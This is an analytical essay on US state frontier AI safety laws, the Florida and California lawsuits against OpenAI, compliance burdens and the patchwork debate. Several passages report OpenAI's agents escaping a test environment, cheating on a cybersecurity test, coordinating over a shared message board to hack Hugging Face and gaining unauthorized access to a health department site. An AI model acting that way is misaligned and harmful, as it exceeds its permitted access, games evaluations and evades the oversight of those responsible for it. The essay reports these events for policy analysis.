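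On June 1, 2026, Florida sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and failing to warn people of its dangers. The state wants damages, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the penalties could reach $10 billion. It is unclear how a court would count violations, but this old, general statute could expose OpenAI to a far larger loss than any of the new frontier laws.

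OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the complaint relied on a federal children's privacy law. The state replied that all its claims rested on Florida law, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. The federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

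On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the lawsuit continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. He also asks the court to restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

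Much of the evidence in Florida's motion for an order to halt ChatGPT development comes from 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. The motion also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by models. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

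The state's motion argues that OpenAI has already endorsed such limits in public: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." That overstates OpenAI's position. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, but a company can favor an industry-wide slowdown and still object to a court order that binds it alone. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

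Scribner writes that OpenAI might have to change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering some services there if the court granted the injunction, though he calls a complete statewide shutdown an extreme scenario. The company could keep minors out with age checks for Floridians alone, and it could turn off the first-person style in Florida or everywhere. But it could block every user in Florida and still violate an order against developing new models. Leaving the state also wouldn't cancel penalties for what OpenAI had already done there.

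At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country. The service came back about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given way on most points. It added clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a step asking users to confirm their age. In the United States, a federal order briefly took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

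As of early December 2026, no ruling on Florida's motion had been reported, and ChatGPT remained available in the state.

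## What developers did as the laws were passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first direct test of the prediction that developers would keep their models from a regulated state. No frontier model withheld from Californians or released late there because of the law is mentioned in two accounts of how companies responded, one by the San Francisco news site Mission Local and the other by Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Such cases could have been missed, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce a model it decides not to offer, and a delay of a few weeks in one state could easily go unnoticed.

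OpenAI, at least, kept releasing models, launching GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Its critics complained about missing safety assessments, not about models being withheld.

Developers held some models back in 2026 because of what the models could do, not because of where customers lived. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public, as Dougherty reported from the signing of the Illinois law. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

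California is also a poor place to test the prediction, because a company that trains its models there would gain almost nothing by geoblocking. The warnings of 2024 and 2025 were about bills that would have banned some releases or held developers responsible for other people's misuse. California's disclosure law is lighter, so a year of normal service under it is weak evidence of how companies would have reacted to those bills. New York and Illinois will provide a better test from January 2027, because a company that leaves those states would have fewer duties.

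A developer that dislikes a disclosure law can also sue. At the end of December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block a different California law, which makes AI companies reveal what data they train on. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A lawsuit costs a large developer far less than leaving the state, and if the developer wins, it can keep its customers there without revealing its secrets.

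### Frameworks and disputes over compliance

Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its own, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. It already had a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that several laboratories publish frameworks, but that some of the commitments in them are too vague to check, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input". At a state hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

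The first public dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that the company's own framework then required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

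A weakness in OpenAI's defence was that, as the company admitted, it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 1047, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

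In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. Under the May framework, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no such tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. It rated Astra's cyber abilities "critical", the highest level in that framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that the May framework explains how its existing practices correspond to particular regulations.

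The second complaint looks harder to answer than the first because it depends on whether a promised assessment exists, rather than on what an unclear phrase means. But three violations at the maximum penalty would cost OpenAI only $3 million. The law did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, although the company could have avoided the argument by waiting until it had assigned the tiers. It either believed that it had complied or thought the legal risk was worth taking.

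Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged February violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Both disputes were about promises OpenAI had written for itself, which gives other companies a reason to promise less.

### A hack that the company did not have to report

A much harder case for the incident rules came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

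The escape fell outside the law because the law defines an incident narrowly. Nobody had died or been injured, and the category for deceptive models excludes behaviour during an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those also fell outside the law. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

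Before the law passed, business groups had complained that 15 days was too short a time to investigate an incident. The 15-day requirement put almost no burden on OpenAI in the summer when one would have expected it to be most burdensome. OpenAI disclosed the hack itself and let outside researchers examine it, but on its own terms. The researchers could study only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May, and they agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had responded.

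This gap is a reason to expect stricter rules. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a critical first step and conclude that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The compliance burden, which is low in 2026, may therefore be higher by 2028.

### How the bills lost their strictest provisions

The laws are light partly because legislators removed the heavier provisions before enacting them. In California, SB 53 started out milder than the vetoed SB 1047. According to a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, while the new bill addressed shutdown only through disclosure. That draft still required annual audits, delayed so that enough auditors could enter the business, but legislators later removed them. According to a later Assembly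 analysis, companies must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and a company can satisfy the "whether" by admitting that it does very little. San Francisco Public Press attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's bill changed more, and only after the legislature had passed it. Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to sign, and the bill would have died if she had done nothing. This gave her leverage, since the sponsors could accept her changes or start again the next year. The industry lobbied her throughout those months, and she first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with California's. Legislators resisted, and the two sides settled on California's text as a base, with several additions from the original bill. The legislature passed the agreed changes as an amendment early in 2026.

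| | New York's bill as passed in June 2025 | New York's law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
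| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Oversight | No dedicated office | A new office, which large developers pay for |

The amendment softened some requirements but added the office, the registration duty and the charge. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them only to describe their approach. The difference matters because a detailed promise is easier to break than a general one, and breaking it carries a penalty.

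NYU Stern also reports that New York dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. It is hard to judge how much lobbyists shaped the final text, because Hochul herself objected that the June bill was vague, and California's law was already available as an alternative. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's convergence on California's law a remarkably quick example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy what California has enacted.

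The cut in penalties probably mattered less to the risk of withholding than it seems. The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue would lose about $1.41 billion by leaving New York for a year, so leaving would have made financial sense only if it expected roughly 47 penalties of $30 million each. Larkfield made only $40 million a year in profit in the state and could have lost more than that to two such penalties. For companies of every size, the ban was a greater threat to availability than the penalties were.

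These negotiations make the withholding argument hard to test. Companies that disliked the June bill could try to change it before it bound them, which cost far less than leaving New York. The bill did change, so nobody found out whether the original version would have driven models away. Bills that become law have been through this kind of bargaining, so it is not surprising that developers can accept them. A critic could fairly reply that the warnings were correct about the bills they addressed and that legislators prevented the damage by listening. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who gave the best-known warning about SB 1047, told Mission Local that she did not regret opposing it.

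### Which companies supported the Illinois bill

When Illinois debated SB 315, the two best-known AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, both supported it, even though it contained the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Anthropic also sent representatives to the signing. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

OpenAI's main reason was consistency. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction by "advancing aligned frameworks". A company already bound by California's law can comply much more easily with a third state's law if it copies most of California's than if it sets different rules. Anthropic had argued since the debate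 over SB 53 that legal duties would stop competition from eroding voluntary safety work.

The audit was also the trade groups' main objection. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill and, much like TechNet, argued that certified auditors, settled methods and accepted safety standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern considers this argument weak because the audit duty doesn't begin until 2028 and covers only whether a company has followed its own framework. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to prepare for such an audit, though it is much less certain that a profession with agreed standards can be built in that time. The objection would be stronger if the auditor had to decide whether a model was safe.

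The split between supporters and opponents is less clear than a list of them suggests. NetChoice's members include Google and Meta. A trade group can fight a bill for members who would rather not oppose it under their own names, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it is content with the bill.

A more cynical explanation for the laboratories' support is that large firms gain from rules they already meet, because complying costs their rivals more. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about OpenAI's later request for tougher rules, said a company of OpenAI's size may already have the systems and money to absorb the costs, while its competitors may not.

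The figures partly support this. If Larkfield spends $2.3 million a year complying with the laws of California and New York, that is a little over 0.1 percent of its $2 billion in revenue. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the same work would take less than 0.005 percent. But the present laws do little to keep out competitors, because 0.1 percent of revenue won't drive anyone out of business and companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from most of the duties. A duty that cost $40 million a year would be a greater obstacle, since it would take 2 percent of Larkfield's revenue and less than 0.1 percent of the larger company's.

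Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company supports a law out of conviction or to burden its rivals, and probably both motives are present. The motive makes little difference to whether the company would withhold its models, because neither one is a reason to leave the state, and expecting the law to hurt competitors is a reason to stay.

Illinois's sponsors also believed that the three states were too important for developers to abandon. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, although they have about 20 percent of the population. If that is right, a developer that left all three would lose far more than their 26 percent share of economic output suggests. The sponsors had a reason to prefer a high estimate, and Dougherty doesn't explain how they reached it.

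### Requests for stricter rules after the hack

In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. According to Constantin, it was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

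These duties would cost much more than publishing a framework. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had already paid for much of this, so a law requiring the same of everyone would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that had not started. This is the strongest reason for the suspicion about its motives. OpenAI also made the request just after an embarrassing failure, when it had good reason to look responsible.

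California's legislature was already working on audits, and on September 9 Governor Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations, which are bodies with the expertise to evaluate the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so for now they add little to the compliance burden. They begin to address the trade groups' complaint that nobody certifies AI auditors, but perhaps too late for the first audits in Illinois, where the audit requirement takes effect on the same day as California's deadline.

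Newsom also issued an executive order in September that set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the state's AI safety laws within two months. One of its questions was whether developers must be able to switch their models off. Anthropic replied in a letter dated October 15, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, describes. It proposed a procedure with several steps:

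1. Outside safety auditors would work inside the leading AI companies, which would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly.
2. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general.
3. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, the state could ask a court to pause the model.
4. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it.

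The fund addresses a familiar weakness of auditing, that an auditor who depends on a client for fees may hesitate to criticize it. Illinois bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor. Anthropic also suggested that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months. It agreed that they should be able to shut down their models quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdown could give false comfort. It also favoured narrower measures, such as turning off a single agent.

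OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations on October 20. It supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models. The two laboratories had taken the same side in Illinois, but they now disagreed about court orders, the only power that could directly take a product off the market.

Anthropic's proposal goes well beyond the enacted laws. Like the ban that New York dropped, it would keep some dangerous models from the public. New York's ban would have left developers to decide in advance what counted as an unreasonable risk and penalized them if they guessed wrong. Under Anthropic's plan, the state would first have to persuade a judge about a particular model, so a company would face less uncertainty and have less reason to withhold a borderline model as a precaution. Because the judge's order could cover internal use and development, a California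 company could not avoid it by refusing to serve Californians.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. On its face, the suit is based on two older and more general laws rather than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, broadly a harm to the community at large.

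The choice makes sense because the emergency office testified that the hack didn't qualify as a reportable incident, and the state doesn't need to show that it did. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the same two charges. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint's opening allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" describes the kind of conduct that SB 53 penalizes, but the complaint uses it as evidence that the company's public assurances were misleading.

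According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. But if the figure is accurate, SB 53's incident rules revealed little of what went wrong in 2026.

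Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public and a few redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. A developer that had expected SB 53 to be its main legal cost in California would have overlooked the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but a court could count many more violations if each misled customer is a separate one. The state also wants an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

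A few days earlier, four nonprofit groups had filed a broader case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes the former xAI. They sued Anthropic despite its support for safety laws. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. The groups cite the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly.

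Neither suit gives a developer much reason to stop serving Californians, because both are largely about how companies build and test their models. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's research environment before any customer had used them. A company that refused every customer in the state could still have to defend the same conduct in court.

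## When several state laws become a patchwork

From January 2027, large developers will have to follow frontier safety laws in three states. The difficulty of complying depends more on how compatible the laws' requirements are than on how many laws there are.

Laws on one subject can repeat one another. California and Illinois both require a framework on the same ten topics, so one document serves both. Laws can also differ and still be compatible, because a company that follows the strictest of them satisfies the rest. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Laws conflict when no single practice satisfies them all. If one state required chatbot companies to keep users' conversations for a year and another required them to delete everything after 30 days, a company would have to run two systems or leave one of the states.

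Only conflicting laws force a company to treat states differently, but compatible laws can give it a good reason to. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), an article from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that Nevada and Illinois generally prohibit AI therapy, while Utah gives providers a legal defense if they test and monitor their chatbots. A company offering a therapy app could comply with all three states' laws by closing it everywhere, but it would rather block Illinois and Nevada and keep its customers in Utah.

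In July 2025 it was still unclear how similar the states' frontier AI bills would be. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) warned in *The State of State AI Law* that very different state laws could create the patchwork that critics feared, while similar ones could become the basis for a shared standard. At the time, New York's bill banned some releases, Michigan's required audits, and California's did neither. The laws that passed are much more alike than those bills were.

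### The three laws compared

The table is based on the enacted texts, including New York's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | How the laws fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Compatible |
| Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Repeat |
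| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail," how it "handles" them | As in California, from 2028 | Compatible |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Compatible |
| Oversight body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Compatible, with separate filings |
| Registration and charge | None | Statement every two years; share of the state's costs | Statement every year; share of the state's costs | Compatible, but each state collects its own charge |
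| Whistleblower rules | Protection, anonymous channel, employee lawsuits | None | Protection, anonymous channel | Compatible |

These differences don't conflict, because a developer can write its framework in the detail New York requires, hire an auditor for Illinois, report incidents within 72 hours, and use the same practices in every state.

Published comparisons of the state laws sometimes get the differences wrong. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the Illinois General Assembly's text sets 72 hours, so a company that relied on the comparison could file 12 days late. Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's anonymous reporting channel as an advance on California's law, but California requires the same channel and has stricter whistleblower rules. Under California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed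 to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Even duplicate duties can add to a developer's legal risk. A company must comply with its own framework in each state, so from 2028 breaking one promise could violate the law in all three. The maximum penalties would total $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one. If the company publishes a single framework, California can also enforce a detailed promise written to satisfy New York. California's attorney general could learn from the public Illinois audit report that the company had departed from its framework.

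The risk of leaks also grows with each state that receives sensitive reports. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing incident reports to other parts of government, while New York's office "may consider" those factors. A developer can't remove this risk by following the strictest state's rule, because a less careful office in another state could still leak its secrets.

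Registration is the hardest requirement to meet by following the strictest state's rule, because a developer that pays Illinois must still pay New York. The paperwork is nearly identical in the two states. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, a developer must list its business names, its offices in the state, its contacts and its main owners. For a privately held company, the main owners are everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, including people who held one in the past five years. Illinois asks for the same list.

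The three state laws also differ slightly in what counts as a release. Illinois exempts a model shared mainly for research, while California and New York exempt only sharing for development or evaluation. A developer that shares an unreleased model with economists studying the labor market might therefore have to publish a release report under the California and New York laws but not under the Illinois one. It could satisfy all three by publishing the report.

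Cities in New York could add their own rules to the state's. Illinois and California bar local rules on frontier models, but New York's law doesn't address local rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

### One incident, three states

Suppose it is March 2028, and Larkfield, the imagined California developer, sells its frontier model in every state. A company in Ohio uses the model to run warehouse machinery. One weekend the model fails to follow a command to stop, and a conveyor belt breaks a worker's arm.

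At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, Larkfield's engineers read the logs and have good reason to believe they lost control of the model. At 2 p.m. they discover it is ignoring the same command at a second warehouse, where people are still at work. Nobody in California, New York or Illinois has been hurt, but the model is in use there, so all three states' laws apply.

| Deadline | What Larkfield must send | Who must receive it |
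|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 7, 2 p.m. | Warning of imminent danger | A suitable authority, such as the police in Ohio |
| Thursday, March 9, 9 a.m. | Incident report | New York's office; the Illinois agency and attorney general |
| Tuesday, March 21 | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services |

One call to the Ohio police could satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states, because each law requires only that the developer tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction. The incident reports can also be identical. They must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, to match the reporting forms, whether the company was using the model internally.

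Larkfield could wait until March 21 to tell California, but it would gain little, since officials in the other states would already have the report and could forward it. Two versions written 12 days apart might also contradict each other, which would be a problem under laws that punish misleading statements. It would be simpler to send one short report to all four offices on Thursday and amend it later, as every state allows.

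The 72-hour deadline therefore becomes the effective national deadline, and California's longer one makes no difference to any company that also operates in New York or Illinois. Larkfield could regain its 12 days by leaving those two states, but it would lose about $60 million a year in profit. Developers that sell in Europe already handle more complicated timetables. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice has four deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health or property.

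### How many state AI laws there are

People who warn of a patchwork usually cite a large number. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) reports that White House AI czar David Sacks cited 1,200 state bills in early 2026 and said that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions." That figure is about right for bills introduced in a year. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 in 2025, nearly twice the 634 in 2024, and *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* counts more than 1,500 for 2026.

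But MultiState found that only 144 of the 1,208 bills, or about 12 percent, became law. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, writes in *What's up with the States* that the vast majority of the bills are "not worthy of concern." Some would require a state agency to write a report, and others would punish people who knowingly spread malicious deepfakes.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the 2025 bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He estimated that about 40 percent were not really about AI, that about 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers, and that about 80 percent of state bills never become law. By these estimates, about 60 of 1,000 bills would bind developers, and about 12 of those would become law. The estimates are rough, and bills that bind developers may pass less often than other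 bills.

Other counts for 2025 also shrink quickly as the category narrows.

| Category | Number in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 | MultiState |
| Bills focused on the private sector | 589 | National Conference of State Legislatures |
| AI-related laws enacted | 144 | MultiState |
| Enacted laws that directly regulate AI companies | 26 | Hayden |
| Frontier safety laws signed | 2 | California and New York |

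The rows come from different trackers, so they aren't exact subsets of one another. Hayden's 26, for example, come from an earlier count of 136 enacted laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a narrower tracker that covers only bills that apply generally to private organizations. In July 2025 it listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

Critics are right that state activity is growing. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked only 86 private-sector bills in 2023. But the number of new laws may have leveled off. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Fourteen of the 109 concerned companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was about to enact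 its frontier safety law, while Connecticut's only frontier safety measure was whistleblower protections for developers' employees.

A count of all state AI bills is almost useless for measuring the burden of the frontier laws. Even a count of the frontier laws alone would be a poor measure, because fifty identical statutes would be easier to follow than two that conflict. Adler asked critics to name actual contradictions instead of citing the number of bills, but there don't seem to be any among the three frontier laws.

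### Clauses that accept federal standards

All three laws let a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the procedure. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own rules. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and as long as it does, the state treats it as complying with the corresponding state duties.

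If the developer breaks the federal standard, it violates state law, even if the standard is only guidance. A developer that chose to rely on a federal agency's voluntary advice could therefore face a state penalty for ignoring advice that the agency itself has no power to enforce.

The clauses save developers less work than they might seem to. In California and New York they cover only incident reporting, so a developer would still need a framework and release reports in both states. New York also requires developers to send it a copy of each federal incident report at the same time they send it to the federal government. A developer would avoid filling out a second form, but New York would still get as much information.

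The Illinois clause covers the whole act, including the framework and the audit, but it is much harder to use. The federal standard must match the state's rules on incident reporting and managing catastrophic risk, and must also require independent audits. Those audits must cover incident reporting, even though the state's own audit covers only the section on frameworks, release reports and related duties. A federal law could therefore be as strict as the Illinois act in nearly every respect and still not qualify.

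A new federal rule might even make the states' requirements less alike. If Congress required only that developers report incidents within ten days, California could accept that rule because it is stricter than the state's own 15-day deadline. New York would probably reject it because it is weaker than the state's 72-hour deadline, and Illinois would have to reject it because it includes no audits. Unless the federal law also displaced the state laws, developers would have a fourth deadline to meet.

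For now, there is little federal law to which the clauses could apply. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The June executive order created a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to models, but that arrangement is not a standard for reporting incidents. Even if a suitable federal standard appeared, state officials would have wide discretion over whether to designate it.

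### Why unusual rules in small states matter most

If a fourth state copied the existing laws, a company would save very little by leaving that state. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill for consistency and called it a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market.

A company can't satisfy an unusual rule with what it already does elsewhere. Suppose complying with a copied law costs Larkfield an extra $300,000 a year, while complying with an unusual one, such as a law requiring an audit by the state's own method, costs $5 million.

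| State | Larkfield's yearly profit there | Copied law, $300,000 | Unusual law, $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $40 million | Stay | Stay |
| Vermont | $750,000 | Stay | Leave |

Larkfield has a reason to leave a state only when the state is small and its rule is unusual. Even then, leaving Vermont makes sense only if geoblocking costs less than about $4 million a year, including the cost of permanently losing customers. The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue, which has $19 million a year at stake there, would stay.

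The total cost of complying in every state, which opponents of state laws sometimes calculate, can be misleading because a developer can leave a state instead of complying. If twenty states the size of Vermont each had a different $5 million rule, complying with all of them would cost $100 million. Larkfield would leave all twenty rather than pay, losing $15 million in profit, and their residents would lose its model. The larger developer would pay the $100 million because it earns $380 million a year in those states.

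Small states can protect themselves by adopting the same rules. If ten states the size of Vermont adopted the same $5 million rule and accepted the same audit, Larkfield could comply once and keep $7.5 million in profit, which would give it a reason to stay in all ten. A small state that wants stricter rules than California's is therefore much safer acting with others than alone.

A true conflict between state laws would also hurt the smaller state. If Vermont prohibited something that California required, and a company couldn't run a separate version for each, it would stop serving Vermont. The frontier laws haven't forced companies to make that choice. The most unusual requirement in them is the Illinois audit, and Illinois is a large state where even Larkfield earns about $20 million a year.

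### Smaller firms

Like the AI Alliance, Engine worries about startups that build on other companies' models, and it argues that rules for large developers "ripple" through to these startups. In 2025 it too predicted that the liability in New York's original bill would lead developers to restrict their models.

As supporters point out, the thresholds exempt these startups from the legal duties, but that doesn't fully answer Engine's concern about the effects on their suppliers. The better reply is that little of the burden can reach the startups. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue passed on $10 million a year in compliance costs, its prices would rise by 0.02 percent, and a startup that spent $100,000 a year on its models would pay $20 more. Losing access to a model would hurt a startup far more, but New York's law no longer includes the liability that Engine expected to cause withdrawals.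 Engine also expected SB 53 to add less cost and uncertainty than SB 1047 would have.

Small firms have a much stronger complaint about other kinds of AI law. Legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, by Engine's count, and at least a dozen became law. Brennen found that most of them build on the same two laws from California and New York, but Republican-backed bills more often require strong age verification and parental oversight. A four-person company with a companion chatbot has to follow these laws directly. Like Bluesky in Mississippi, it may find blocking a state cheaper than building a system to comply with that state's law.

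The exemption from the frontier laws also depends on states continuing to use the same thresholds. The Michigan bill, which was not close to passing in mid-2026, has no revenue test. According to CSIS, it would cover developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the past year. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $150 million from investors to spend on training could have to undergo a yearly audit in Michigan. Illinois requires such an audit only of companies with more than 25 times that revenue.

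## How far the Constitution lets one state regulate a national product

A developer that objects to a state law can ask a federal court to strike it down without waiting for Congress to act. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from that power a limit on the states, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Its main purpose is to prevent trade wars like those the states waged on one another before they adopted the Constitution.

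### Discrimination, excessive burdens and effects elsewhere

Courts are strictest about discrimination, where a state favors its own businesses over outside competitors, for instance by taxing only milk from the next state. Such laws almost never survive. The three frontier laws apply the same thresholds to developers wherever they are headquartered, so they are mostly safe on this point. One clause in New York's act is less secure, because it exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state but not the same research at a Massachusetts university. This matters little in practice, because a university would have to train a frontier model first, and a court could deal with the exemption without touching the rest of the act.

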